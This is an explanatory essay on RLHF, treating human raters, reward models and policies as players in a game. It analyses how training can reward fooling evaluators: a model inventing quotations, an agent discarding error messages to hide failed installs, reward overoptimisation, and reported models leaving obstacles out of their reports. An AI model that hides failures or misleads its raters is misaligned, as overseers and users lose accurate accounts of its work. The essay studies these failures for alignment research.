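# Human raters and reward models as players in the training of language models

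## How human ratings become a reward, and why raters can be called players

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where they can recognise a good answer but cannot write a formula for one. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their comparisons, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to Atari games and simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised 2026) describes RLHF as now one stage among several. Models also train on written examples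 and on problems with checkable answers, and AI systems supply many of the judgements that once came from people.

The policy is the language model in training, seen as a rule that maps prompts to answers. An evaluator is any person or system that scores those answers. Raters are human evaluators, either paid annotators or users who give feedback. A reward model predicts raters' judgements and stands in for them during training. A grader is an automated process that scores outputs, such as a set of unit tests or a model used as a judge.

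### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts from a model that can already follow a request. To make one, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparing is easier than scoring out of ten, and Christiano and colleagues had found that people also do it more consistently. The comparisons were still noisy, with Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreeing with one another about 73% of the time.

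The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. To do this, they minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, averaged over all the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected.

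That formula has no term for truth. A high score predicts, imperfectly, that raters would pick the answer. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted the choice about 72% of the time for contractors whose judgements they had been trained on, and about 70% of the time for other contractors.

In the last step the policy $\pi$ trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

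The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Developers want the penalty because the reward model was trained on answers much like the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable for very different text. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still had this penalty in 2026. It penalizes drift towards better answers as much as drift towards answers that merely score well. No human rates the answers during this step, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

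### Three rewards that can disagree

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is what raters would approve given the time and attention they have. The training reward is the score the policy trains on, usually a reward model's output.

One of their tasks shows how these differ. The policy reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picks one of two answers to a question about it, and writes an argument for that answer. A rater then has three minutes to decide which answer is right. The three responses below and their scores are illustrative.

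| Response | True reward | Human reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pick, hesitant argument | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong pick, confident argument with a made-up quotation | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Wrong pick, one confident phrase repeated ten times | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

The made-up quotation gets past the rater, who has no time to look for it in the passage, and it scores well with a reward model that learned from raters in the same hurry. The repeated phrase would fool nobody, and it scores highest only because the reward model has learned that confident wording goes with approval and extends that pattern too far. Wen and colleagues regard this second kind of failure as less harmful, since people who notice bad output can reject it. Christiano and colleagues saw an example in the video game Pong. When they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned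 to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys that anyone watching could recognize as a failure.

Wen and colleagues compared the three rewards in a programming task. A program earned the true reward if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. The raters, students with ten minutes per program, tended to write two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers gave the training reward to programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The training reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), while the true reward correlated with them at 0.49. The training reward therefore imitated the raters well, but like them it could miss errors that simple tests don't catch.

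The policy can exploit rater errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. Lambert lists several such errors. Raters put too much weight on the opening of an answer, and they favour length, certain formatting, and agreement with their own views. Random errors make the scores noisier but give the policy nothing to exploit, because they don't favour one kind of answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

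The human reward can also differ from the true reward even when no one makes a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training. For the final evaluation, the contractors were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. A contractor who followed the training instructions perfectly would still have rewarded some answers that the researchers did not want.

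### Who moves, what they know, and what pays

A game in the mathematical sense consists of players who have moves, information and payoffs. The players need not be hostile, and some may not even know they are playing.

The developers set the rules by choosing the raters, writing the instructions, and fixing the time limits and pay. The raters then compare answers, and the policy adjusts to the reward model built from their comparisons. Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh answers from the improved policy, though most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons used answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

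A rater has the prompt, the answers, the instructions and limited time. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had not written the prompts themselves, so they also had to guess what the user meant. The policy has the prompt, but no description of the rater or list of what the rater checked, and it receives the evaluator's verdict only as a change to its parameters. Over tens of thousands of prompts, though, those changes provide a good deal of information about what evaluators overlook. On the task with the long passage, the policy has also processed the whole text, while the rater has had three minutes with it.

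Wen and colleagues paid their question-answering raters $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so these raters gained by being right and had no stake in the policy's score. Pay can still distort what a rater reports. The programming raters earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, $4 or $2 at 75% confidence, and a flat $2 for saying they were unsure. A rater with no idea whether a program works can expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability. Outside experiments, pay often cannot depend directly on being right because there is no answer key.

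The policy's payoff is the training reward minus the drift penalty. "Payoff" here means only the quantity that training increases; the policy need not want it or represent it. Biologists apply game theory to animals and plants in the same way, with reproduction as the payoff.

So the two sides cooperate only partly. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of a cooperative game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, and the human may only state preferences. That fairly describes the intention, but in practice the policy's payoff is an estimate of the human's reward, so the two sides stop cooperating wherever the estimate is wrong.

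Much of the game-theoretic work on training language models studies a different game. In the standard two-player version, which *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out, both players are policies. Each produces an answer, and a model of human preferences decides which one wins. The solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, apart from the effect of the drift penalty. Raters are not players in this game. Their preferences only determine which answers win, so if they reliably prefer the made-up quotation, the winning policy makes up quotations.

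Calling the rater a player means that the analysis includes the rater's own choices, such as how long to look at an answer, what to check, and when to give the benefit of the doubt. Pay and time limits affect these choices, which in turn determine the policy's best response, the strategy that earns it the most reward given what the other players do. The rater's beliefs matter as well as their preferences, because a rater who wants only correct answers will still approve a wrong one that looks right.

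### Three senses of "playing the evaluator"

People who say that a model games its raters may mean quite different things. Three senses are worth keeping apart, in rising order of what they attribute to the model:

1. Training selects outputs that fit the evaluator's errors, and nothing in the model represents the evaluator.
2. The model's output varies with cues about who is judging.
3. The model holds beliefs about the evaluator and acts on them.

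Sense 1 follows from the arithmetic of training. The policy that maximises the objective given earlier has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$. Of the first two responses in the table, the one with the made-up quotation scores 1.2 higher than the honest one. Suppose the starting model gives the honest one ten times as often. With $\beta = 0.5$, the made-up quotation gains on the honest response by a factor of $e^{2.4}$, about 11, and becomes slightly more common. With $\beta = 2$, it gains by a factor of only 1.8 and stays rare. The calculation does not assume that the policy has any information about the raters.

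For sense 2, imagine that the policy makes up quotations when the prompt suggests a hurried layman and quotes accurately when it suggests a specialist. This could be a habit triggered by the wording of the prompt, without any prediction of what the reader will check. Varying answers by reader is also not exploitation in itself, since a child and a physicist who ask about gravity should get different answers. The variation is suspicious when accuracy changes along with tone.

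Sense 3 requires something that works as a belief, for instance that this grader never opens the source text. If the belief changed, the behaviour should change too, even if the wording of the prompt stayed the same. The distinction between senses 1 and 3 matters to a developer who replaces hurried raters with careful ones. A policy that plays its evaluator only in sense 1 will keep making up quotations until further training removes the habit. A policy that does so in sense 3 might stop as soon as it learned of the change, and start again wherever it believed nobody was checking.

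An early example of sense 1 comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work by Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and evaluators judged it from video clips. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Selection is enough to explain this result, although OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators", which sounds like sense 3. Some hand positions looked like a grasp on a flat screen, people preferred those clips, and training made such positions more common. As a remedy, the researchers drew thick white lines into the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

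Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a possibility much nearer to sense 3 in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond and can predict what its cameras will show. Another component, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. It is trained on answers that people gave for scenes simple enough to judge. One reporter that fits this training is a "direct translator", which puts what the system has worked out into human terms. Another is a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still appears in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

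As long as people label every training scene correctly, both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If people make predictable mistakes, the simulator scores higher. Suppose 20 labels in 1,000 are wrong because a scene misled the person. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels, and the translator matches 980. The simulator can do this without any wish to deceive, since matching the labels only requires predicting what a person would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu presented it as a counterexample that a safe training method would have to rule out, regardless of how likely it was, and not as an observation of any existing model.

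## Writing down what the rater sees and believes

In the robot-hand experiment and the diamond thought experiment, people judge a scene from a camera image that leaves something out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and proved what RLHF does in it. The rater in their model sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever has the higher expected value under that belief.

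### From what happened to what the rater thinks happened

An AI agent working on a computer takes the machine through a series of states. Every state has a true reward, and the rewards along a whole series $s$ add up to its return, $G(s)$. A policy $\pi$ produces the series $s$ with probability $P^\pi(s)$, so on average it earns

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s P^\pi(s)\, G(s)$$

Developers want to maximise $J$. The rater sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file or a video clip, and the observation function $O$ may turn several different series into the same observation. After seeing an observation $o$, the rater gives each possible series $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid o)$. These probabilities are the rater's belief, and the return as the rater estimates it is

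$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

This formula uses the true $G$, so the rater has the right values and can be wrong only about which sequence of states occurred.

When the rater compares two observations, the Bradley–Terry formula applies with estimated returns in place of scores: the probability of preferring $s_1$ to $s_2$ is $\sigma\big(G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_1) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s_2)\big)$, apart from a constant for how consistent the rater is. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons the learner knows every choice probability, and inverting $\sigma$ turns each one back into a gap between two estimated returns. The reward model therefore learns $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, up to an additive constant that makes no difference to training. The policy then trains to maximise

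$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_s P^\pi(s)\, G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)$$

A policy does well on $J$ by making good outcomes likely, and on $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ by making the rater think they are likely. Because comparisons are unlimited, the training reward matches the human reward exactly. This rules out the failure in which a repeated phrase fools only the reward model, so any failure in this setting comes from the rater's beliefs.

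### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can err in two directions. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error $E^+$ and an underestimation error $E^-$ for each series:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)\big)$$

$\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are the rater's overestimation and underestimation, averaged over the series that a policy $\pi$ produces. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates it more (higher $\bar E^+$) and it scores better (higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$), and overjustification if the rater underestimates it less (lower $\bar E^-$) but its true value $J$ is lower.

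Better-informed raters can be part of a failure when informing them takes effort away from the task. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student needs only fifteen minutes to report on last week's work, which leaves the rest for planning. If the report takes the full hour, the adviser knows more but the project is worse off.

Their main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same series always produces the same observation. Let $\pi^*$ maximise $J$ but not $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ maximise $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but not $J$. Then $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must show, relative to $\pi^*$, deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

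The proof is short. For any series, at least one of the two errors is zero, and $E^+(s) - E^-(s) = G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) - G(s)$. Averaging gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ raises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow too, which requires $\bar E^+$ to rise or $\bar E^-$ to fall. A rise in $\bar E^+$ together with the higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in $\bar E^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

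This argument doesn't require either policy to be optimal. Lang and colleagues prove the step as a separate lemma for any two policies, so it also covers a half-finished training run, provided that training has raised $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and lowered $J$. The theorem does not give the size of either error.

The identity is easiest to use when every answer is either right or wrong and the rater either accepts or rejects it. Then $J$ is the share of answers that are right, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share that the rater accepts, $\bar E^+$ is the share that are wrong but accepted, and $\bar E^-$ is the share that are right but rejected. Suppose training lifts acceptance from 50% to 60% while accuracy stays at 50%. Then raters must be accepting a larger share of the wrong answers (a higher false positive rate), rejecting fewer right answers, or both. Rejecting fewer right answers would be an improvement,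 so a rise in approval without a rise in accuracy is ambiguous until someone measures both kinds of error.

RLHF can also select a policy that is better than the rater believes but still not the best one. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the rater cannot tell action $a$ from action $b$, or action $c$ from action $d$. Action $a$ is the best of the four and $b$ is a disaster. The rater fears the disaster when it sees the observation that $a$ and $b$ share, so RLHF settles on $c$. The rater underestimates $c$ too, because $c$ looks the same as $d$, which is slightly worse.

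### Hidden errors and long logs

The theorem does not determine which of the two failures occurs. Lang and colleagues work out which one does in an example where an agent installs software in a user's terminal and the rater sees only the log file. After installing the drivers for a graphics card, the agent can stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. If it tries, it can log normally or modify the command to discard error messages. A successful installation shows up in the log either way, but a failed one leaves no trace if the agent has discarded the errors.

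Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA earns 10 more. A failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$, because the user would rather know about it. The attempt succeeds with probability $p$. When the log shows the driver installation and nothing about CUDA, the rater assigns probability $p_H$ to the agent having hidden a failure and $1 - p_H$ to it having stopped after installing the drivers.

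To the rater, that silent log is worth $1 - p_H(5 + r)$. A log with a visible failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. Discarding errors changes the log only when the installation fails, so it scores better than normal logging exactly when

$$1 - p_H(5+r) > -4, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

The threshold is 5/6 (about 83%) when $r = 1$ and 50% when $r = 5$. The table gives the three policies' average returns for $r = 1$ in two situations.

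| After installing the drivers | True return, $p = 0.5$ | Rater's estimate, $p = 0.5$, $p_H = 0.5$ | True return, $p = 0.1$ | Rater's estimate, $p = 0.1$, $p_H = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, normal logging is actually the best policy, but RLHF selects the policy that discards errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. The rater considers a hidden failure as likely as an innocent stop, but still scores a silent log (−2) higher than a visible failure (−4), so RLHF favors hiding errors.

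More suspicion would fix this case. At $p_H = 0.9$ the rater's estimate for discarding errors drops to 3.3, below the 3.5 for normal logging. But the same suspicion makes the outcome worse when the installation rarely works. With $p = 0.1$ the agent should stop after the drivers, but the suspicious rater thinks the resulting silent log is probably a cover-up. RLHF therefore picks the logged attempt, which fails nine times in ten and shows only that the agent is hiding nothing. This overjustification lowers the true return by 3.5.

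Lower suspicion does not help either, because below the threshold the agent goes back to discarding errors. Stopping can never score best in this example as long as CUDA has any chance of installing. When an agent that discards errors fails, it leaves the same silent log as one that stops, and sometimes it succeeds. So at any fixed level of suspicion, RLHF fails to teach the agent to stop when $p$ is between 0 and 1/3, where stopping is truly the best choice.

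The second example reverses what silence means. The agent has installed Python and may now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A "verbose" option records successes too, but it produces a long log that the user would rather not read, which carries a penalty of $r$. Success adds 5 to the return and failure subtracts 1. With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, installing NumPy with normal logging is truly best, with an average return of 2 on top of Python's. Installing it with the verbose option averages 1.5, and stopping after Python adds 0.

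Let $p_D$ be the rater's belief that a silent log means a quiet success. The rater then values stopping at $5p_D$. When $p_D$ exceeds 0.3, RLHF trains the agent to stop, and the rater credits it for work it never did. Below 0.3, RLHF trains the agent to use the verbose installation. RLHF never favors the quiet installation, because its log looks the same as stopping when it succeeds and shows the failure when it fails.

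Lang and colleagues also simulated both examples, learning rewards from the exact choice probabilities of an artificial rater. The learned policy switched where the formulas predict in every CUDA setting and in all but four of the NumPy settings. The simulations used no people or language models, so they check the derivation but don't show what real raters believe about a silent log.

### Recovering the true return

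If the rater's beliefs are the problem, a developer who knew them might be able to correct for them. This works in the NumPy example. If $p_D = 0.9$, the rater values the silent log at 4.5 more than stopping is really worth. The learner can work out what stopping is worth from the other logs, which the rater reads without doubt. Since the rater gave a quiet success a probability of 90%, that success must be worth $4.5 / 0.9 = 5$, which is correct. A policy trained on the corrected return installs NumPy quietly.

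The correction fails in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had asked for errors to be discarded. If the rater considers these two histories equally likely, adding 10 to the return of a success with errors discarded and subtracting 10 from the return of a success with normal logging changes none of the rater's choices. A learner that settled on the altered return would value a success with errors discarded at 21 and one with normal logging at 1, and it would train the agent to discard errors. Perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs would not prevent this, because no observation distinguishes the two histories.

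The general result treats the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ with a row for each observation and a column for each series of states. The rater's choices reveal $\mathbf{B}G$, the estimated return of each observation, up to a constant. Another return $\tilde G$ fits the same choices if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \,\cap\, \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

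Here $c$ is a constant. The kernel $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes to the return that average out to zero under every belief the rater might form. The matrix $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of individual states, so its image $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant. The NumPy example meets this condition, but the CUDA example does not.

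Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings where standard RLHF had chosen a wrong policy. It led to the right policy in all but the CUDA example with $p = 0.5$. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that setting too.

In practice a developer would know the beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity and the errors in the assumed beliefs are small enough, the resulting errors in the return are at most proportional to them. The constant of proportionality can be large, though. In the NumPy example, if the true $p_D$ is 0.9 and the developer assumes 0.8, the estimated value of a quiet success is 5.6 instead of 5. If the true $p_D$ is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, the belief is off by the same amount, but the estimate is 2.5, half the correct value.

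### Beliefs about features

Nobody forms a probability for every sequence of states a computer could pass through. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replaced these sequences with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security hole. Let $f_i(s)$ be the degree to which feature $i$ is really present, $b_i(o)$ the degree to which the rater believes it is present, and $w_i$ how much the rater cares about it. The true return and the rater's score are then

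$$G(s) = \sum_i f_i(s)\, w_i, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_i b_i(o)\, w_i$$

The developer has to infer the weights $w_i$ from the scores. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater scores four code samples based on their vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One sample contains a vulnerability that the rater misses. The rater believes none of the samples has one, so the scores would be the same whatever weight the rater put on vulnerabilities. A learner could fit the scores perfectly with a positive weight on vulnerabilities, and then reward unsafe code.

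Adding a fifth sample, in which the rater does spot a vulnerability, solves the problem. Suppose the rater gives it −4 and gives 1 to the sample with the missed vulnerability, which looks like plain valid code. Validity must then be worth 1 and a vulnerability −5, so the developer can correct the return of the sample with the missed vulnerability from 1 to its true value of −4.

More generally, the scores determine the true return if the real feature values of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the feature values that raters believed they saw. For this to hold, raters must notice each kind of possible flaw at least some of the time. The harder requirement is that the developer must know which features are really present and which ones the rater missed. In the code example, someone must know about the vulnerability in the sample that fooled the rater.

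Lang and Forré suggest that a capable AI model could supply this knowledge. Its internal activations on the full record of events would stand in for the real features. The same model, given what the rater saw and prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would stand in for the rater's beliefs about those features. An earlier, less capable checkpoint might serve instead. The developer would fit weights that predict the ratings from the believed features, then apply the same weights to the real ones. The developer need not know in advance exactly which features people use, as long as a linear map converts the model's features to theirs and preserves their beliefs.

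This means deliberately building a human simulator alongside a model of what really happened, and using the difference between them. Lang and Forré have not tested the idea. They call the belief-matching step the most speculative part, because a model prompted to answer like a fallible person may still represent the truth internally. Their guarantee also assumes numerical scores, and it can fail with pairwise comparisons because these determine scores only up to a constant.

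### How much the assumptions matter

The corrections require knowing the rater's beliefs. The main theorem does not, but it depends heavily on those beliefs staying the same when the policy changes. Lang and colleagues show that if the rater knew the policy exactly, understood the environment and updated beliefs by Bayes' rule, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Such a rater would read a silent log as a certain failure if the agent always discards errors, and as an innocent stop if the agent always stops. In the 50% case, the rater's estimate for the agent that discards errors would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3. Real raters cannot know a policy this well, but the exploit depends on their beliefs lagging behind the policy, and they could catch up if they later learned what had happened in some of the silent runs.

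The model represents the rater's suspicion of missing evidence with $p_H$. A rater who doesn't know that error messages can be discarded has $p_H = 0$ and is the easiest to exploit. But the examples show that being equally suspicious of every agent can make matters worse for one that has nothing to hide.

Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not compute expected returns and choose by a formula. They regard the assumption as optimistic, since raters who depart from it would probably do no better. They also construct a case in which no rule for choosing between observations would help. Action $c$ is best, but it usually looks the same as the worse action $b$ and occasionally leads to the outcome of a third action, $a$. If raters favour the observation that $b$ and $c$ share, the policy picks $b$, which produces it every time. If they favour the other observation, it picks $a$.

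The theorem can be true even if training rarely or never produces the exploit. It compares exact optima and leaves out the drift penalty, which can keep a rare exploit rare even though it scores higher. In the 50% case with $\beta = 0.5$, a starting model that discards errors once for every thousand normally logged attempts would end up doing so only about 7 times per thousand. If the model never tries the exploit during training, no reward can reinforce it.

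The rater is also less of a player here than in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Lang and colleagues fix the observation function in advance, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters had to choose which parts of the passage to read. One could define $O(s)$ as whatever the rater read, but it would then depend on time, pay and effort, which Lang and colleagues don't model. A rater who opens the terminal and checks whether CUDA runs has changed $O$, and remedies that give raters more information also change it. Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that report on their own work, although a user of a language model often has little other information about what it did.

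None of this requires the policy to represent the rater. The only beliefs in the formulas are the rater's. In the simulations, the policy was a choice of one action for each of about seven states, which a standard algorithm calculated from the learned rewards, and it still discarded the error messages. Lang and colleagues call this deception (sense 1 above) under a definition that requires only the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The theorem does not depend on or support the claim that a model adapts to cues about its judge (sense 2) or acts on beliefs about it (sense 3).

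Current models sometimes leave similar gaps in their reports. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who reads such a report, or who uses a simulated booking assistant that hides a failed tool call, is in much the same position as the rater with the silent log.

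The resemblance does not show that ratings caused the omissions. A model might also leave out obstacles because the written examples it learned from rarely mention any, or because it was trained to be brief. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can therefore often report an obstacle when prompted to, but this is consistent with all three explanations. Tying the behaviour to Lang and colleagues' mechanism would require showing that evaluators gave higher scores to reports that left out the obstacle, and that omissions became more common as the model trained on those scores.

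## Deciding whether the evaluator is fixed or adapts

The rater in Lang and colleagues' model is a fixed evaluator, one that keeps the same scoring rule for a whole training run, whatever the policy does. Once training finds an error in that rule, the policy can exploit it again on later prompts. An adaptive evaluator changes its scoring or its checks in response to the policy, so each exploit eventually stops working and training rewards the policy for keeping up with the changes. Four common evaluators differ in how much they adapt and why.

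| Evaluator | Aim | Speed of adaptation | Who moves first | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | None of its own; it returns a score | None during the run | The evaluator | Finding its errors once |
| Reward model retrained between rounds | Match raters' comparisons of recent answers | Once per round | The policy, whose answers become the new training data | Finding errors that the last comparisons missed |
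| Human rater who learns | Approve good answers without too much effort | From one answer to the next, or never | Usually neither | Errors the rater has not yet discovered |
| Opponent in self-play | Win more comparisons than the policy | At every update | Usually neither | Answers that no rival reliably beats |

Retraining makes a reward model agree better with raters about the policy's current answers, including those that fool the raters. Raters can adapt only if they find out about their mistakes, so a rater who approves an incorrect program and never learns it was wrong is, for training purposes, a fixed evaluator.

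Self-play is a way of training for the two-policy game described earlier, and Cai and colleagues describe a move in the field from fixed opponents towards it. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an example of how the target can keep moving. Three equal groups of annotators rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A policy that always trains to beat its latest rival will cycle through the three answers forever, though no annotator has made a mistake. The stable solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

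The preference model that picks the winner is fixed, so its errors persist for as long as a frozen reward model's would. A checker trained alongside the policy, however, would be an evaluator that adapts.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons, then optimised answers against one of these smaller models, which they kept frozen.

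They did this in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Either way, the true score rose, peaked and fell while the frozen model's score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The true score, measured from its starting level, followed

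$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. In the best-of-$n$ formula the true score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and by $d = a/b$ the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to 60,000.

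Larger reward models withstood more optimisation but, surprisingly, larger policies did not exploit the reward model more. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between the two scores. This finding may not apply to current models. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3 policies too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Their experiment is about selection (sense 1) and provides little evidence about a policy that acts on beliefs about its evaluator.

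Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy drift by a divergence of at most $K$. The average gain in true reward then satisfies

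$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit has a simple source. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average.

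The limit on how far the language model drifts should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3 units of divergence. Drifting further gains nothing and risks following the reward model's errors.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ did nearly as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

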